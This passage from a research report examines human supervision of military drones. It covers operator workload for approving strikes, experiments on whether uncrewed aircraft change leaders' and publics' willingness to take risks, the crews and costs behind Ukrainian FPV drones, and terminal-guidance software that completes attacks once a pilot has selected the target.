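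The exercise did not test that kind of approval, because printed tags, similar to QR codes, stood in for civilians, enemies and bombs. A robot's camera read the tag and a look-up table identified the object, so nobody had to decide whether a blurred figure was carrying a rifle or a shovel. Adams and colleagues expect that less reliable recognition, or even a few live video feeds, would add to the commander's work. In earlier exercises, the team had found video of little use outdoors because the pictures were poor and the robots often lost contact. Inside buildings, the robots had no contact at all.

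Experience from another DARPA competition suggests how much the tags simplified matters. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a team whose robots explored tunnels and reported the objects they found to a single supervisor. The team had planned for very little human involvement, but at its first event the supervisor noticed that the robots sometimes reported the wrong type of object or the wrong location. The supervisor's workload then grew substantially as the team added robots, until better software reduced it. In terms of the break-even condition, the checks were valuable because a person could catch the robots' mistakes, but each additional robot made the checks harder to keep up.

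### Three ways to keep a person involved

A person can approve each attack, approve a group of targets together, or set the area, time and type of target before launch. The table compares the operator's workload for 100 drones, using invented times of 30 seconds to check one target and one minute to check ten together.

| Method | Operator's time during the mission | Last chance to use new information |
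|---|---|---|
| Approve each attack | 50 minutes | Seconds before impact |
| Approve targets in groups of ten | 10 minutes | When approving the group, unless the operator can recall the drones |
| Set area, time and target type beforehand | None | Before launch |

Operators exercise the most judgement when they approve each attack, as a Harop operator does. But this requires a working link to every drone when it is ready to attack, and 100 drones cannot strike together if one person needs 50 minutes to approve them. Under time pressure, an operator may start approving targets without examining them, a problem known as approval fatigue.

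Letting the operator veto a strike instead of having to approve it saves time, and the most automated version of Cummings and Mitchell's software, which worked this way, lost the least capacity. But when the operator is distracted, a drone that needs approval keeps circling and the mission suffers, while a drone that fires unless vetoed will fire, even if it has wrongly identified someone as a target.

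Approving targets in groups suits objects that look alike and stay where they are, such as aircraft parked on a military airfield. Seeing them together may even help, since a close-up of one target may not show what stands next to it. The method works less well for a moving column, where a group of ten approved vehicles may include an ambulance. A mistaken group approval may also cause ten wrong strikes instead of one. Similarly, one of the OFFSET commanders was anxious at the start of each mission because "a single signal misstep can have very negative consequences".

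Crews used the Harpy by setting limits beforehand. This method does not limit the number of drones or depend on a radio link. *GURU* reports that DARPA's CODE programme, which let one commander supervise several cooperating aircraft, included trials without communications or satellite navigation. In those conditions, an aircraft can follow only the instructions it already has.

How much this matters depends on how tight the limits are. Suppose an average of two civilian lorries an hour drive into the search area, and the drones might mistake them for military ones. Drones will encounter about two lorries per mission if they search for an hour, but only about one every three missions if they search for ten minutes. Halving the area would reduce the number further. If the drones attack only active radars, the lorries may not matter, so a commander could set limits beforehand for radars and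 still require individual approval for vehicles.

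## Do commanders and publics take more risks with uncrewed aircraft? Cases and experiments, 2010 to 2026

A commander who sends 100 drones into a search area expects to lose some of them. If nobody minds the loss, the commander may send drones on missions too dangerous for a crew, or send them more often. The break-even condition leaves this out because it assumes a fixed number of attacks. A force that launches twice as many attacks with the same checks will make roughly twice as many mistakes.

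Researchers have mostly studied this by asking officers and members of the public about two versions of the same situation, one with a crewed aircraft and one with an uncrewed aircraft. People risk uncrewed aircraft more readily and are less inclined to retaliate when they lose one. The evidence that drones make people more willing to start a fight is weaker. Very little of this research concerns machines that choose their own targets.

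### Two predictions

Critics of armed drones argue that leaders will use force more often if they have less to lose. The UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR 2023) warned that armed drones may make force politically easier to use by making it look less risky. Sarah Kreps and John Kaag call this a moral hazard, a term from insurance for the carelessness of people who know that someone else will pay for their mistakes. With drones, the harm falls mostly on people who live where the drones strike.

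In *Wargame of Drones*, Erik Lin-Greenberg (2022) gives two reasons to expect a state to show restraint after an enemy shoots down its drone. Losing a machine provokes less anger than losing a crew, and it gives leaders less reason to destroy the weapon that shot it down.

Both predictions can be right, because one is about sending an aircraft and the other is about responding to its loss. Vercesi (2026) reports that Lin-Greenberg, who wrote *The Remote Revolution*, told a Boston University audience in February 2026 that drones make confrontations more frequent but generally less intense.

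### Two aircraft lost to Iran

On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down a Global Hawk, a large US Navy surveillance drone. President Donald Trump called off air strikes that the US military had prepared in response. He wrote the next day that the strikes would have killed about 150 people, which he considered out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned drone. He had already told reporters that a person on board "would have made a big, big difference". The United States launched a cyberattack instead. The World (2022) concluded that the shootdown did not start a wider war because the aircraft was a drone.

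The Global Hawk cost $130 million, more than 30 times as much as a Predator. On price alone, the United States would have had a strong reason to strike. Trump instead explained the decision not to strike by pointing to the absence of a crew and to the Iranians whom the strikes would have killed.

In April 2026, during the US war with Iran, an Iranian missile hit an F-15E fighter with a crew of two. *US special forces rescue second F-15 airman from Iran* (Stewart and Alaa El-Din, 2026) reported on 5 April that American forces had rescued the wounded weapons officer, two days after the crash. According to Ynet's *Broken back, no food, Iranian forces closing in* (2026), he climbed a 7,000-foot ridge with several broken bones and hid from Iranian forces until 92 US troops came for him. Rescuing the crew took 155 aircraft.

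The loss of a crewed aircraft can therefore lead to further losses, as commanders risk more people and aircraft to rescue the crew. A downed drone has no crew to rescue, though its wreck may hold secrets. Uncrewed vehicles may also reduce the risk to rescuers. In December 2026, Simkins (2026) reported in *US F-16 goes down near Iran, pilot rescued by drone boat* that an uncrewed boat had picked up a pilot near the Strait of Hormuz.

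The two cases are better evidence about rescue than about retaliation. In 2019 the United States was deciding whether to start fighting, but by April 2026 it was already fighting, so it is hard to say how much the loss of the F-15E added to its willingness to strike.

Two shootdowns by Turkey in 2015 provide a closer comparison. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia took no visible action. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The crew was not the only difference, since a second shootdown within weeks is harder to ignore than the first. Losing a crew also does not always lead to retaliation. In 1969, North Korea shot down a US reconnaissance plane, killing 31 Americans, and the United States mobilised a large force but did not strike.

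### After the shootdown

Lin-Greenberg ran the same simulated crisis several times to isolate the effect of having a crew on board. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams, each acting as a US planning staff. A fictional country had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over a US ally's territory, and each team had 30 minutes to plan a response. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was an MC-12, a small crewed plane, and that all four people on board had died.

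| Action or concern | Teams that lost a drone (of 4) | Teams that lost a crew (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Planned a recovery operation | 1, only "if easy" | 2 |
| Wanted to punish the attacker | 0 | 2 |
| Worried that retaliation would escalate the crisis | 4 | 2 |
| Worried about looking weak | 3 | 2 |

Seven teams is a small sample, but all three that had lost a crew proposed strikes, and none of the other four did. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three teams were going to propose strikes anyway, the chance that they would be those three was 1 in 35.

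The teams that lost a drone joked about it, and one participant called the Predator "a mostly disposable asset", much as Pentagon testers had called it attritable in 1999. But most of these teams still worried about looking weak, and all of them planned some response, such as a diplomatic protest or a show of force. One team planned to send fighter jets to escort future drone flights and threatened to use force after another attack. That plan would have given up the drone's main advantage by putting pilots in danger to protect it.

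Because the crew of the MC-12 had died, the wargames could not show whether people were reacting to the deaths or to an attack on a crewed aircraft. Lin-Greenberg therefore surveyed 158 US military officers, telling some that the pilot had died and others that the pilot had been captured or rescued. The officers chose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited air strike on the missile site. On average, they favoured a stronger response to an attack on a crewed aircraft than to one on a drone, even when the pilot survived.

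*Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force*, a 2016 survey experiment published by the Washington think tank CNAS, found a similar gap among the American public. Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Ben FitzGerald asked 259 people to imagine that another country had shot down a U.S. aircraft over disputed territory. If the lost aircraft was a drone, 23% supported shooting down the next military plane the other country sent, crewed or not. If the lost aircraft had a crew, 64% did.

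The results were nearly the same in a separate group of 656 people, many with military or drone experience. But among 263 people in India, the gap was small enough to be due to chance, and many more were willing to escalate over a drone. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that Indians may be more used to cross-border clashes. Lin-Greenberg's evidence for restraint comes from American forces and officers, so it may not apply to countries with a long-running border dispute.

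Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to give way to stronger responses if repeated drone losses begin to limit what a force can do, which would happen sooner to a country with few drones.

### Sending more drones, and shooting more of them down

The CNAS survey also asked whether people would send an aircraft into disputed territory if it had a 50% chance of being shot down. Almost 52% of the Americans would send a drone, and fewer would send a crewed aircraft. Of the same group, 72% supported shooting down another country's drone, compared with 45% for a crewed aircraft.

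These answers allow a very rough estimate of whether drones add to the danger overall. Suppose two countries make each decision with a probability equal to the share of Americans who supported it. A drone incident then leads to escalation with a probability of 0.52 × 0.72 × 0.23, or about 9%. The figure for crewed aircraft depends on support for sending one, which CNAS reports "dropped by 10 percent", suggesting about 42%. The probability of escalation would then be about 12%, so drones would make escalation less likely.

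That 10-point drop is probably a misprint, however. CNAS calls the 27-point gap over shooting aircraft down "much smaller" than the gap over sending them. It also describes the gap over sending them as statistically significant, which a 10-point gap between two groups of about 130 people would not normally be. If support dropped *to* 10%, the probability of escalation is only about 3% with crewed aircraft, and drones triple it. Survey shares are not real probabilities, but the calculation shows that even with restraint after a loss, drones can cause more escalation in total if countries send them often enough.

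Lin-Greenberg found in another wargame that leaders may also be more prone to shoot down a rival's drones when they expect no retaliation. Events in Europe in 2025 followed a similar pattern. According to MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, Russia frequently flew drones into NATO territory, and NATO countries typically tried to shoot them down. When three Russian fighter jets entered Estonian airspace that September, NATO intercepted them but did not try to shoot them down.

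### Does the public support more wars?

In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), Walsh and Schulzke tested whether drones make the American public more willing to attack. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 adults to imagine being the secretary of defense and to choose between planned attacks presented in pairs. The attacks differed in weapon, target, purpose, chance of success, likely harm to civilians, and who supported or opposed them abroad.

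People preferred drone strikes to attacks by ground troops, but the difference between drones and crewed aircraft was too small to be statistically significant. They also cared less about whether an attack used drones or ground troops than about whether it had a high chance of killing civilians.

In another experiment, Walsh and Schulzke described a planned attack on al-Qaeda bases in Yemen to two groups, of 1,000 and 1,202 people. Some people read that the United States would use drones, others that it would use crewed aircraft, and others that it would use paratroopers. In the representative group of 1,000, the odds of giving the attack the strongest support were 28% lower for paratroopers than for drones. Again, support was not clearly higher for drones than for crewed aircraft.

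Walsh and Schulzke attribute this to decades of American air superiority, when enemies rarely shot down US pilots. They expected the public to keep seeing air attacks as safe until the country began losing pilots in a conventional war. Their surveys predate the losses over Iran in 2026, which may have widened the gap.

Even the preference for drones over ground troops may have little to do with the weapon itself. A person who reads that the government has chosen drones may assume the mission is too dangerous for soldiers. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, repeated the comparison in three experiments but told people the weather had determined the choice. Support for drones and ground troops no longer differed. James Walsh worked on both studies, so he was correcting his own earlier result.

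Walsh and Schulzke also tested directly for moral hazard, in which drones make force seem to have so few downsides that people support a strike even when they know of a good alternative. Participants read about a plan to help Iraqi troops defend a bridge, using drones, crewed aircraft or ground troops. Half read that alternatives to American intervention, such as dropping weapons to the Iraqis, were likely to work, and half read that they were not. Contrary to the moral hazard prediction, a good alternative made people 10% to 20% less likely to support the attack, whichever of the three the United States planned to use.

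This is good evidence against the strongest version of the moral hazard argument, in which people stop caring about alternatives, but weaker evidence against a milder version in which they care less. The estimated effect of a good alternative was about a sixth smaller for drones than for ground troops, and the experiment, with 1,147 people divided among three weapons, was too small to reliably detect a difference of that size.

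Presidents and officials decide whether to launch drones, and they can act without majority public support. Lin-Greenberg cites research in which US presidents and security officials were more willing to deploy drones than crewed aircraft. A preference for drones that barely changes public opinion could still affect a decision that a few people make in private.

Low losses may also change how enemies see a threat. Theorists of deterrence have usually argued that a threat is more believable when it requires a sacrifice, because a country that is bluffing would not want to make one. Amy Zegart, a Stanford political scientist who surveyed military officers, argues that drones can make threats credible even when they require little sacrifice. Stanford News' *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds* lists suitability for long conflicts among drones' advantages.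 An enemy has less reason to wait for a country to give up if that country can keep attacking for years without losing pilots. If Zegart is right, leaders have another reason to rely on drones, but her survey concerns whether threats are believable, not whether the people making them take more risks.

### Uncrewed is not the same as cheap

The experiments by Lin-Greenberg, CNAS, Walsh and Schulzke, and McDonald and Walsh all compared attacks that put soldiers or aircrew at risk with attacks that did not. None compared a cheap drone with an expensive one, so they are better evidence of how much people value a crew than of the effect of falling prices.

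Price probably matters because it determines how many drones a force can buy, and therefore how many it can risk. Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald, who study military technology, argue that whether autonomous systems change war will depend on their cost. The owner of an expensive drone such as the Global Hawk already avoids risking a crew, but it has few of these aircraft and must limit how often it risks them. A force with thousands of cheap drones can take the same risk every day. It can also lose more drones before the losses begin to limit its operations, which is when Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to weaken. Low prices should therefore prolong restraint after losses and encourage more missions, though these experiments tested neither effect.

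### Willingness to let a machine choose

In most of this research, taking a risk means being willing to lose an aircraft. The drone in Lin-Greenberg's wargames carried no weapons, and CNAS asked only about sending aircraft and shooting them down. Walsh and Schulzke asked about missile strikes, but in the Yemen experiment intelligence agencies had already located the bases, so approving the strike did not mean agreeing to let a drone search Yemen and decide for itself whom to attack. In the MIT News article about his 2025 book on drones, Lin-Greenberg names greater autonomy as an open question.

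A wargame that the research organisation RAND published in 2020 addressed the question more directly. Its players commanded forces with autonomous systems and could change how much freedom those systems had. Some players signalled resolve by giving the systems more freedom. The systems' speed also led to escalation that the players had not intended.

This result suggests a limit to the idea that uncrewed aircraft make crises safer, because restraint after a loss requires someone with enough time to decide not to retaliate. In 2019 Trump could call off the strikes because the order to attack still depended on him. If software had been able to fire back at the missile site without his approval, the fact that the Global Hawk had no pilot would have made no difference unless someone had programmed the software to account for it.

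Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and scholar, has surveyed officers more directly about their trust in AI-enabled drones. Their trust varied with how the military would use the drone and who would oversee it. An officer can be willing to lose a drone without trusting it to tell a soldier from a farmer, so a survey that measures only one of these attitudes cannot establish the other.

Walsh and Schulzke told participants about attacks that killed civilians. They led some participants to expect fewer deaths because the weapon was precise. Those participants felt more regret and more sympathy for the victims' families than the others did, and they were less satisfied with the attack. The effect was weaker when the precision weapon put American personnel at risk.

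In a second experiment, people were less willing to support an attack that endangered civilians unnecessarily, even when the target directly threatened the United States. Neither experiment involved a drone that chose its own target, but they suggest that a government using drones may face more criticism for a mistaken attack, because it can no longer blame the mistake on the danger to its own soldiers.

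## Ukraine, 2022 to 2023: cheap drones that needed more people

The small attack drones that spread across the battlefields of Ukraine had nobody on board, but they needed a crew on the ground, often within 10 kilometres of the target.

Russian and Ukrainian forces both began using first-person-view (FPV) drones in late 2022, according to the Institute for the Study of War. The pilot wears goggles that show the picture from the drone's camera. Most FPV drones are expendable and carry an explosive into the target. They were cheap because the pilot did the seeing, steering and choosing that expensive electronics do in a missile.

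*I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) describes drones whose makers left out the compass, satellite receiver and inertial navigation to save money. Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, served on a Ukrainian FPV team for six months in 2024 and 2025. The design came from racing drones, which are agile but unstable, so a pilot could not hover over a target while deciding what to do. A Switchblade 300, by contrast, has an onboard computer that flies it to the target the operator picks.

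### One strike and the people it took

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (July 2026), counted three to six people needed for one FPV drone to hit a target. Earlier accounts describe much the same division of labour.

FPV pilots have a narrow view, so another soldier first flies a photography drone with a zoom lens to find a vehicle and mark its coordinates. A commander then decides whether to attack. Defense One's *Deadly but tricky to fly* (2023) quotes an instructor who said that FPV drones could not exist without the photography drones.

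An engineer attaches the explosive to the FPV drone and connects it. The drone maker RSI Europe says this is often the most dangerous job on the team, because the engineer has to leave cover to do it. About a quarter of the drones Jajcay's team received had a fault that kept them from taking off, and the team usually discovered it at this stage. Someone also has to watch for jamming and for other drones on the same radio frequency. The team sometimes waited half an hour for a free frequency.

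After launch, a navigator who can see the reconnaissance video talks the pilot towards the target, using landmarks such as a tree or a building. RSI Europe notes that the pilot may never see the target directly. The radio link often fails near the ground, so the pilot may have to aim from higher up and let momentum carry the drone to the target. The reconnaissance operator watches the impact. In good conditions, Jajcay's team needed about 15 minutes from the request to the strike.

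Nearly all of this work went into making the mission succeed. Nobody tried to save the drone, because a successful attack destroyed it. The crew could prevent harm by refusing a target or steering away from it, and the commander who approved the attack could answer for the result, but these jobs took little time. Four people working for 15 minutes do an hour of labour in total. If examining and approving the target takes two minutes of that hour, legal and moral supervision is about 3% of the labour. The two minutes are a guess, but even ten would leave most of the hour for finding the target, arming the drone and flying it.

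Having a human pilot did not guarantee restraint either, because the pilot could intend the harm. The Institute for the Study of War describes the deliberate use of piloted drones against civilians.

The mission term in the break-even condition for supervision, v·Δq, was enough by itself to justify the crew. An FPV drone without a pilot would have hit almost nothing, so even a commander who cared only about destroying vehicles would have used a pilot.

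### Millions of drones at a few hundred dollars each

According to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army, seven Ukrainian companies were making about 5,000 drones a year in 2022. Most later figures come from officials, who had reason to advertise a success. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026) attributes the plan for 2026 to a deputy defence minister and also gives totals for earlier years. Two successive defence ministers gave figures for FPV drones alone, one in UNN's *Ukraine produces more than 96% of drones for the army* and the other in Hubina's *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025* (2025). The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) gives capacity, not output. The Georgetown Security Studies Review has different numbers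 for 2023 and 2024.

| Year | Drones of all types | FPV drones |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Molloy: about 5,000 | Georgetown Security Studies Review: a few thousand |
| 2023 | Euromaidan Press: 800,000; Georgetown Security Studies Review: 600,000 small drones | – |
| 2024 | Euromaidan Press: 2.2 million | UNN: over 1.5 million; Georgetown Security Studies Review: over 2 million |
| 2025 | Euromaidan Press: at least 4 million | Hubina: 3 million delivered to the armed forces |
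| 2026 | Euromaidan Press: 7 million planned | National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine: capacity for over 8 million |

Molloy gives 4.5 million FPV drones for 2025, but that is probably the total for all types of drone. *Game of drones* (2025), from the Warsaw research institute OSW, projected about the same number for all drones and just over 2 million for FPVs.

Prices are harder to track because Ukraine classifies most of its drone procurement. An FPV drone cost around $400 in 2025, according to Defence Blog's *What Ukraine’s drones really cost*, and Jajcay puts the materiel for one sortie at about $500. OSW reports that state contracts in 2024 covered 1.6 million drones for 114 billion hryvnias. That averages roughly $1,700 each, but the total presumably includes much larger aircraft.

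Competition lowered some prices. Contracts in one round of FPV tenders came in about 25% below the expected value, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *MoD Defence Procurement Agency saved nearly UAH 511 million*. But a drone that trails 10 kilometres of optical fibre, which makes it immune to jamming, cost about twice as much as a radio-controlled one when Jajcay wrote. In April 2026 the ministry let suppliers adjust their contract prices for fibre-optic drones because component costs kept changing, according to *Ministry of Defense allows adjustment of contract prices for fiber-optic drones*.

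An FPV drone sortie cost $500, while a mortar shell cost less than $100 and a good crew could put one on the target in under five minutes. Ukraine turned to FPV drones in 2023 largely because it was short of artillery ammunition.

### Pilots were harder to replace

Training a soldier to fly an ordinary quadcopter cost $35 at the end of 2023, Defense One reported. Training an FPV pilot cost six or seven times as much, or $210 to $245, which was still less than the price of one drone.

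Training time was the greater burden, and it grew. In June 2023 Michigan Public (2023) described a five-day course for military drone pilots run by Anton Frolov. By December, Frolov's school was teaching FPV pilots for two weeks, and Maria Berlinska, who founded the training organisation Victory Drones, thought a motivated student needed about 30 days. Jajcay gives five weeks for the standard course, although most pilots he met had learned at the front. By May 2026 an FPV course took close to two months, according to Kyiv Post's *So Where Does Ukraine Get So Many ‘Ace’ Drone Pilots From?*. In one brigade, new pilots then flew for about three months under supervision before they could handle most missions alone. These courses had different standards, but training fairly clearly got longer.

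Berlinska estimated in late 2023 that Ukraine needed 10,000 FPV pilots. Her organisation had trained 1,000 in ten months, and Frolov's school was adding 80 a month. At those rates, the two schools alone would have needed more than four years to reach her figure. *Inside Ukraine's efforts to bring an 'army of drones' to war* (Pannell and Weintraub, 2023) quotes a minister who said Ukraine had trained 10,000 drone pilots between November and May, but he did not separate FPV pilots from people flying easier drones.

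The shortage of people outlasted some shortages of equipment. In 2026 the Ukrainian official Oleksandr Kamyshin said the country was making more interceptor drones than it was using and now had to train more crews, according to Novyny.LIVE's *Ukraine produces more interceptor drones than it uses*. Some units were short of other drones. OSW estimated in October 2025 that a brigade used several hundred FPV drones a month but needed about 2,500.

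Crews also became targets. In January 2024 Euromaidan Press (2024) described piloting as relatively safe, and soldiers were lining up for the job. From February 2025 a Russian organisation called Rubicon began hunting drone operators systematically. In RFE/RL's *Inside Rubicon, The Elite Russian Drone Unit Wreaking Havoc On Ukraine's Troops*, the military analyst Rob Lee said that one Ukrainian brigade had reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in one location in a week. That is an extreme case, but it is hard to reconcile with Molloy's statement that drones strike "at no risk to the operator".

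Even reaching a launch position became dangerous. Suspilne's *Killzone Donbas* (2025) reports that by late 2025, FPV crews set out almost a day before their shift and walked the last 5 to 12 kilometres, which could take from a few hours to three days. One operator said in Semafor's *Russian unit targets Ukraine drone pilots* (2025) that drones, unlike pilots, were easy to replace.

### The crew's share of the bill

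Pay gives a minimum estimate of what these people cost. The Ukrainian Land Forces' *Three Contract Types* gives an example in which a drone pilot earns 120,000 hryvnias, or about $2,680, for a month of combat duty in 2026. Most of that is a combat supplement of 100,000 hryvnias, which is based on a government resolution of February 2022, according to ArmyInform's *Military pay components and types of payments* (2026), so pay in 2023 was probably similar.

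Suppose a crew has four members who each earn this amount, and that the explosive and other supplies add $100 to the price of each drone. The crew's labour then costs $10,720 a month, or $107 a sortie if it flies 100 sorties and $536 if it flies 20.

| Price of the drone | Crew's share at 100 sorties a month | Crew's share at 20 sorties a month |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 5% | 20% |
| $1,000 | 9% | 33% |
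| $400 | 18% | 52% |
| $200 | 26% | 64% |

The crew's pay is the same in every row, so its share of the cost rises as the drone gets cheaper. Misses make each hit more expensive but don't change the shares, because each miss wastes labour and materiel in the same proportion.

The number of sorties matters as much as the price of the drone, and it is uncertain. Molloy puts Ukraine's consumption in 2025 at more than 200,000 drones a month. Operators told the Kyiv Post in 2026 that 25,000 to 40,000 pilots were flying in combat, which gives five to eight drones a month per pilot. Many of those pilots fly reusable drones, but even if only a third flew FPVs, the average would be 15 to 24. Elite units fly far more sorties. Asia Times reports that the Birds of Magyar flew over 11,600 in March 2025, which would have taken 580 crews at 20 sorties each or 116 crews at 100. For an ordinary crew, the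 right-hand column is probably closer, and in that column the people already cost more than the drone.

The table leaves out training, vehicles, shelter and casualties, and casualties could easily outweigh the rest. At an invented rate of one crew member lost per 1,000 sorties, each $100,000 of value the army places on a crew member adds $100 to the average cost of a sortie. However, charging all of the reconnaissance operator's pay to the FPV drone overstates the drone's cost if that operator also finds targets for artillery.

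### The incentive to save labour

Leaving the guidance computer out of an FPV drone made sense in 2022 because the computer would be destroyed with the drone, while a pilot could fly another one an hour later. That advantage shrinks when pilots are scarce, take months to train and fly only 20 sorties a month. At that rate, software that let two people do the work of four would save $268 in wages per sortie, so it would be worth buying for a single-use drone if it added less than $268 to the price. For a crew that flies 100 sorties a month, the limit is only $54. Automation therefore saves the least in wages per sortie for the busiest crews, although it may increase their hits the most.

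Bondar and Mande call software "the only way out" of the demand for people. Richard Drake makes a similar case in *One Operator, Many Platforms*, a 2026 guest commentary for RUSI. He treats human attention as the limit on how many cheap drones a force can use, and wants to raise fan-out by having one operator supervise several drones. The operator would still authorise attacks but would no longer fly the drones.

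An FPV drone's crew is large only relative to the drone's price. Drake notes that older types of drone can need up to 150 or 200 people each. Drones can also replace other soldiers. Ukrainian military sources told OSW that about a dozen operators with enough drones could hold several kilometres of front that had needed dozens of people in trenches. An army may accept a labour-intensive weapon if it keeps infantry out of the trenches.

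Crews also scout, judge whether a target is really destroyed and learn how the enemy is adapting, none of which shows up in a count of strikes. Participants at a conference described in CSET's *The Future of Drones in Ukraine* said that a drone that worked three months earlier might no longer be relevant, and that makers depended on pilots to tell them what had changed. The Atlantic Council reports Berlinska's argument that up to 90% of success depends on the team's training. She runs a training organisation, so the percentage deserves some caution, but Jajcay's account of faulty drones and crowded frequencies supports the general point. This is a good argument for keeping skilled people close to the drones, but a weaker one for having a person steer every drone to its target, since a crew could scout and learn while software steered.

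### Points for confirmed hits

Ukraine has also given crews a reason to keep watching their targets. Under the ePoints scheme, units earn points for killing or wounding soldiers and destroying equipment, and exchange the points for more drones in an online government market. "The more you destroy, the more you receive," the head of Brave1, the agency that devised it, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). About 95% of drone units were using the market in 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “points-for-kills” procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front*.

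A unit has to submit video before it can collect its bonus. Officials check the footage in Delta, the army's battlefield software, as Digital State UA's *Drone Bonus Program* explains. The President of Ukraine said drones struck nearly 820,000 targets in 2025, more than 2,200 a day, and that every strike was recorded. Somebody usually has to keep a reconnaissance drone pointed at the target to film the strike. Suspilne's reporters watched the crew of a small winged attack drone tell its command that it had hit a rocket launcher but had no footage because the reconnaissance drone was facing the wrong way.

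This requirement protects the job of checking the video better than the job of flying the drone. A camera can film an attack whether a pilot or a computer is steering, so a unit could automate the last part of the flight and still claim its points. Reviewers check the video after the strike, too late to prevent a wrong one.

The tariff also shows how much both armies depend on their crews. In 2025, destroying a tank earned eight points and killing a drone pilot earned 25, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The government also uses points to encourage restraint, awarding ten times as many for a prisoner as for a kill. But a crew that turns away from a doubtful target may have used up a drone and has no hit to submit for points. In the break-even condition, the points raise *v*, the value of a successful attack to the crew, but don't change *h*, the crew's share of the harm from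 a wrong one.

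## Ukraine, 2023 to 2025: jamming and drones that finish the attack alone

Pilots controlled FPV drones over a radio link. As both armies got better at jamming that link, the need for a pilot became one of the main reasons attacks failed. Engineers tried software that could finish an attack once the pilot had chosen the target, and they also tried replacing the radio link with a cable, which could not be jammed.

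### When the link fails

CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report by Kateryna Bondar, describes two kinds of Russian jamming. Portable jammers protect valuable equipment within a radius of about 200 to 300 metres, so a drone loses contact just as it closes in. Larger jammers disrupt much wider areas.

The Christian Science Monitor reported in November 2024 that jammers, which once protected only the most valuable equipment, had become common in trenches and on ordinary vehicles. In July 2024, a Ukrainian official said that the hit rate of most FPV units had fallen to between 30% and 50%, and that the rate for new pilots could be as low as 10%.

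By Jajcay's count, 43% of his team's sorties hit the intended target and exploded, while enemy jamming brought down 31%. Ukrainian jammers caused another 3% to fail because nobody had warned the team, and interference from other drones caused at least 3% more to fail. Infantry with portable jammers sometimes switched them on when they heard any drone, without checking whose it was. The success rate fell to between 20% and 30% if Jajcay included missions his team had to turn down because of weather, faults or jamming.

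Some of the losses to jamming were avoidable, since commanders occasionally insisted on a flight when enemy jammers were almost certainly on. But the basic problem was that the drone needed its pilot for the whole flight. Having a pilot raised the chance of success until the drone came within a jammer's range, where needing one lowered it. The mission term in the break-even condition, *v*·Δq, therefore changed sign a few hundred metres from the target.

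### Handing over the last stretch

With terminal guidance, the pilot flies the drone to the area and searches for a target through its camera, as before. The pilot then marks the target on the screen and hands the steering to software, which follows the target's image as it moves and keeps the drone heading towards it. While the link holds, the pilot can still make small corrections, for example to aim at a tank's thinner armour. If the link fails, the drone flies on to the target. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* (2025) puts the automated part of the flight at the last 100 to 1,000 metres.

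A person still selects the target. Reuters' *Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge* (2025) reports Ukraine's stated position that a human must make any decision to strike. The software's limits are another reason to leave the choice to a person. In the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, Bondar said the software could distinguish a tank from a human, but nobody had solved how to distinguish a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian.

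The pilot can lose the wave-off, the option of calling off the attack. A drone flying at an assumed 20 metres per second covers 100 metres in five seconds and 1,000 metres in 50. If the link fails 1,000 metres from the target and a civilian car then stops beside it, nobody can steer the drone away.

Finishing the attack alone is a smaller change for FPV drones than it would be for a Harop, because FPV pilots often lost the link near the ground anyway. A jammed drone that can't guide itself can also endanger bystanders, because it comes down with its explosive wherever it loses contact.

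Terminal guidance can also make the pilot's choice less exact. A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex told Reuters reporters Pavlov and Hunder that his system had learned to recognise motorcycles, cars and other objects. If he set a point while the drone was still 2 or 3 kilometres from a car, the system would adjust to the car by itself. At that distance, a vehicle fills very little of a cheap camera's picture, so the pilot may be approving a shape he cannot identify. Mex credited the system with a strike 20 kilometres away on what "appeared to be" a Russian tank. A reconnaissance drone with a better camera can identify the target before the attack, so there is good reason to keep one overhead even when the attack drone no longer needs help steering.

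### Where the hit rates come from

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. The figures come from Bondar's interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, not from a trial. Several interviewees from different Ukrainian organisations agreed that the numbers were correct. Their agreement is some evidence, since some of them had watched hundreds of attacks. But they may also have been repeating a number already in circulation, and the companies among them had guidance systems to sell.

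The size of the improvement depends on the skill of the pilots used for comparison. Operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap FPV drones usually had a success rate of 10% to 15%, but that highly skilled pilots reached 30% to 50%. A hit rate of 70% to 80% is at least 3.5 times the general figure of 10% to 20%, but only 1.4 to 2.7 times the skilled pilots' rate. If the best units received the first guided drones, their skill would account for part of the apparent gain.

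It also depends on what counts as a hit. Crews expected a guided drone to strike within a "reasonable radius", meaning it would probably hit a tank but not necessarily a weak spot. Jajcay counted a hit only if the drone found the right target, reached it and exploded. In about 10% of his team's sorties, the drone reached the target but the explosive failed. So 53 of every 100 drones reached their targets, and 43 of those 53 (81%) exploded. A hit rate of 80% by his definition would therefore require almost perfect guidance or more reliable explosives. His team had already reached 53% by the looser definition without any guidance.

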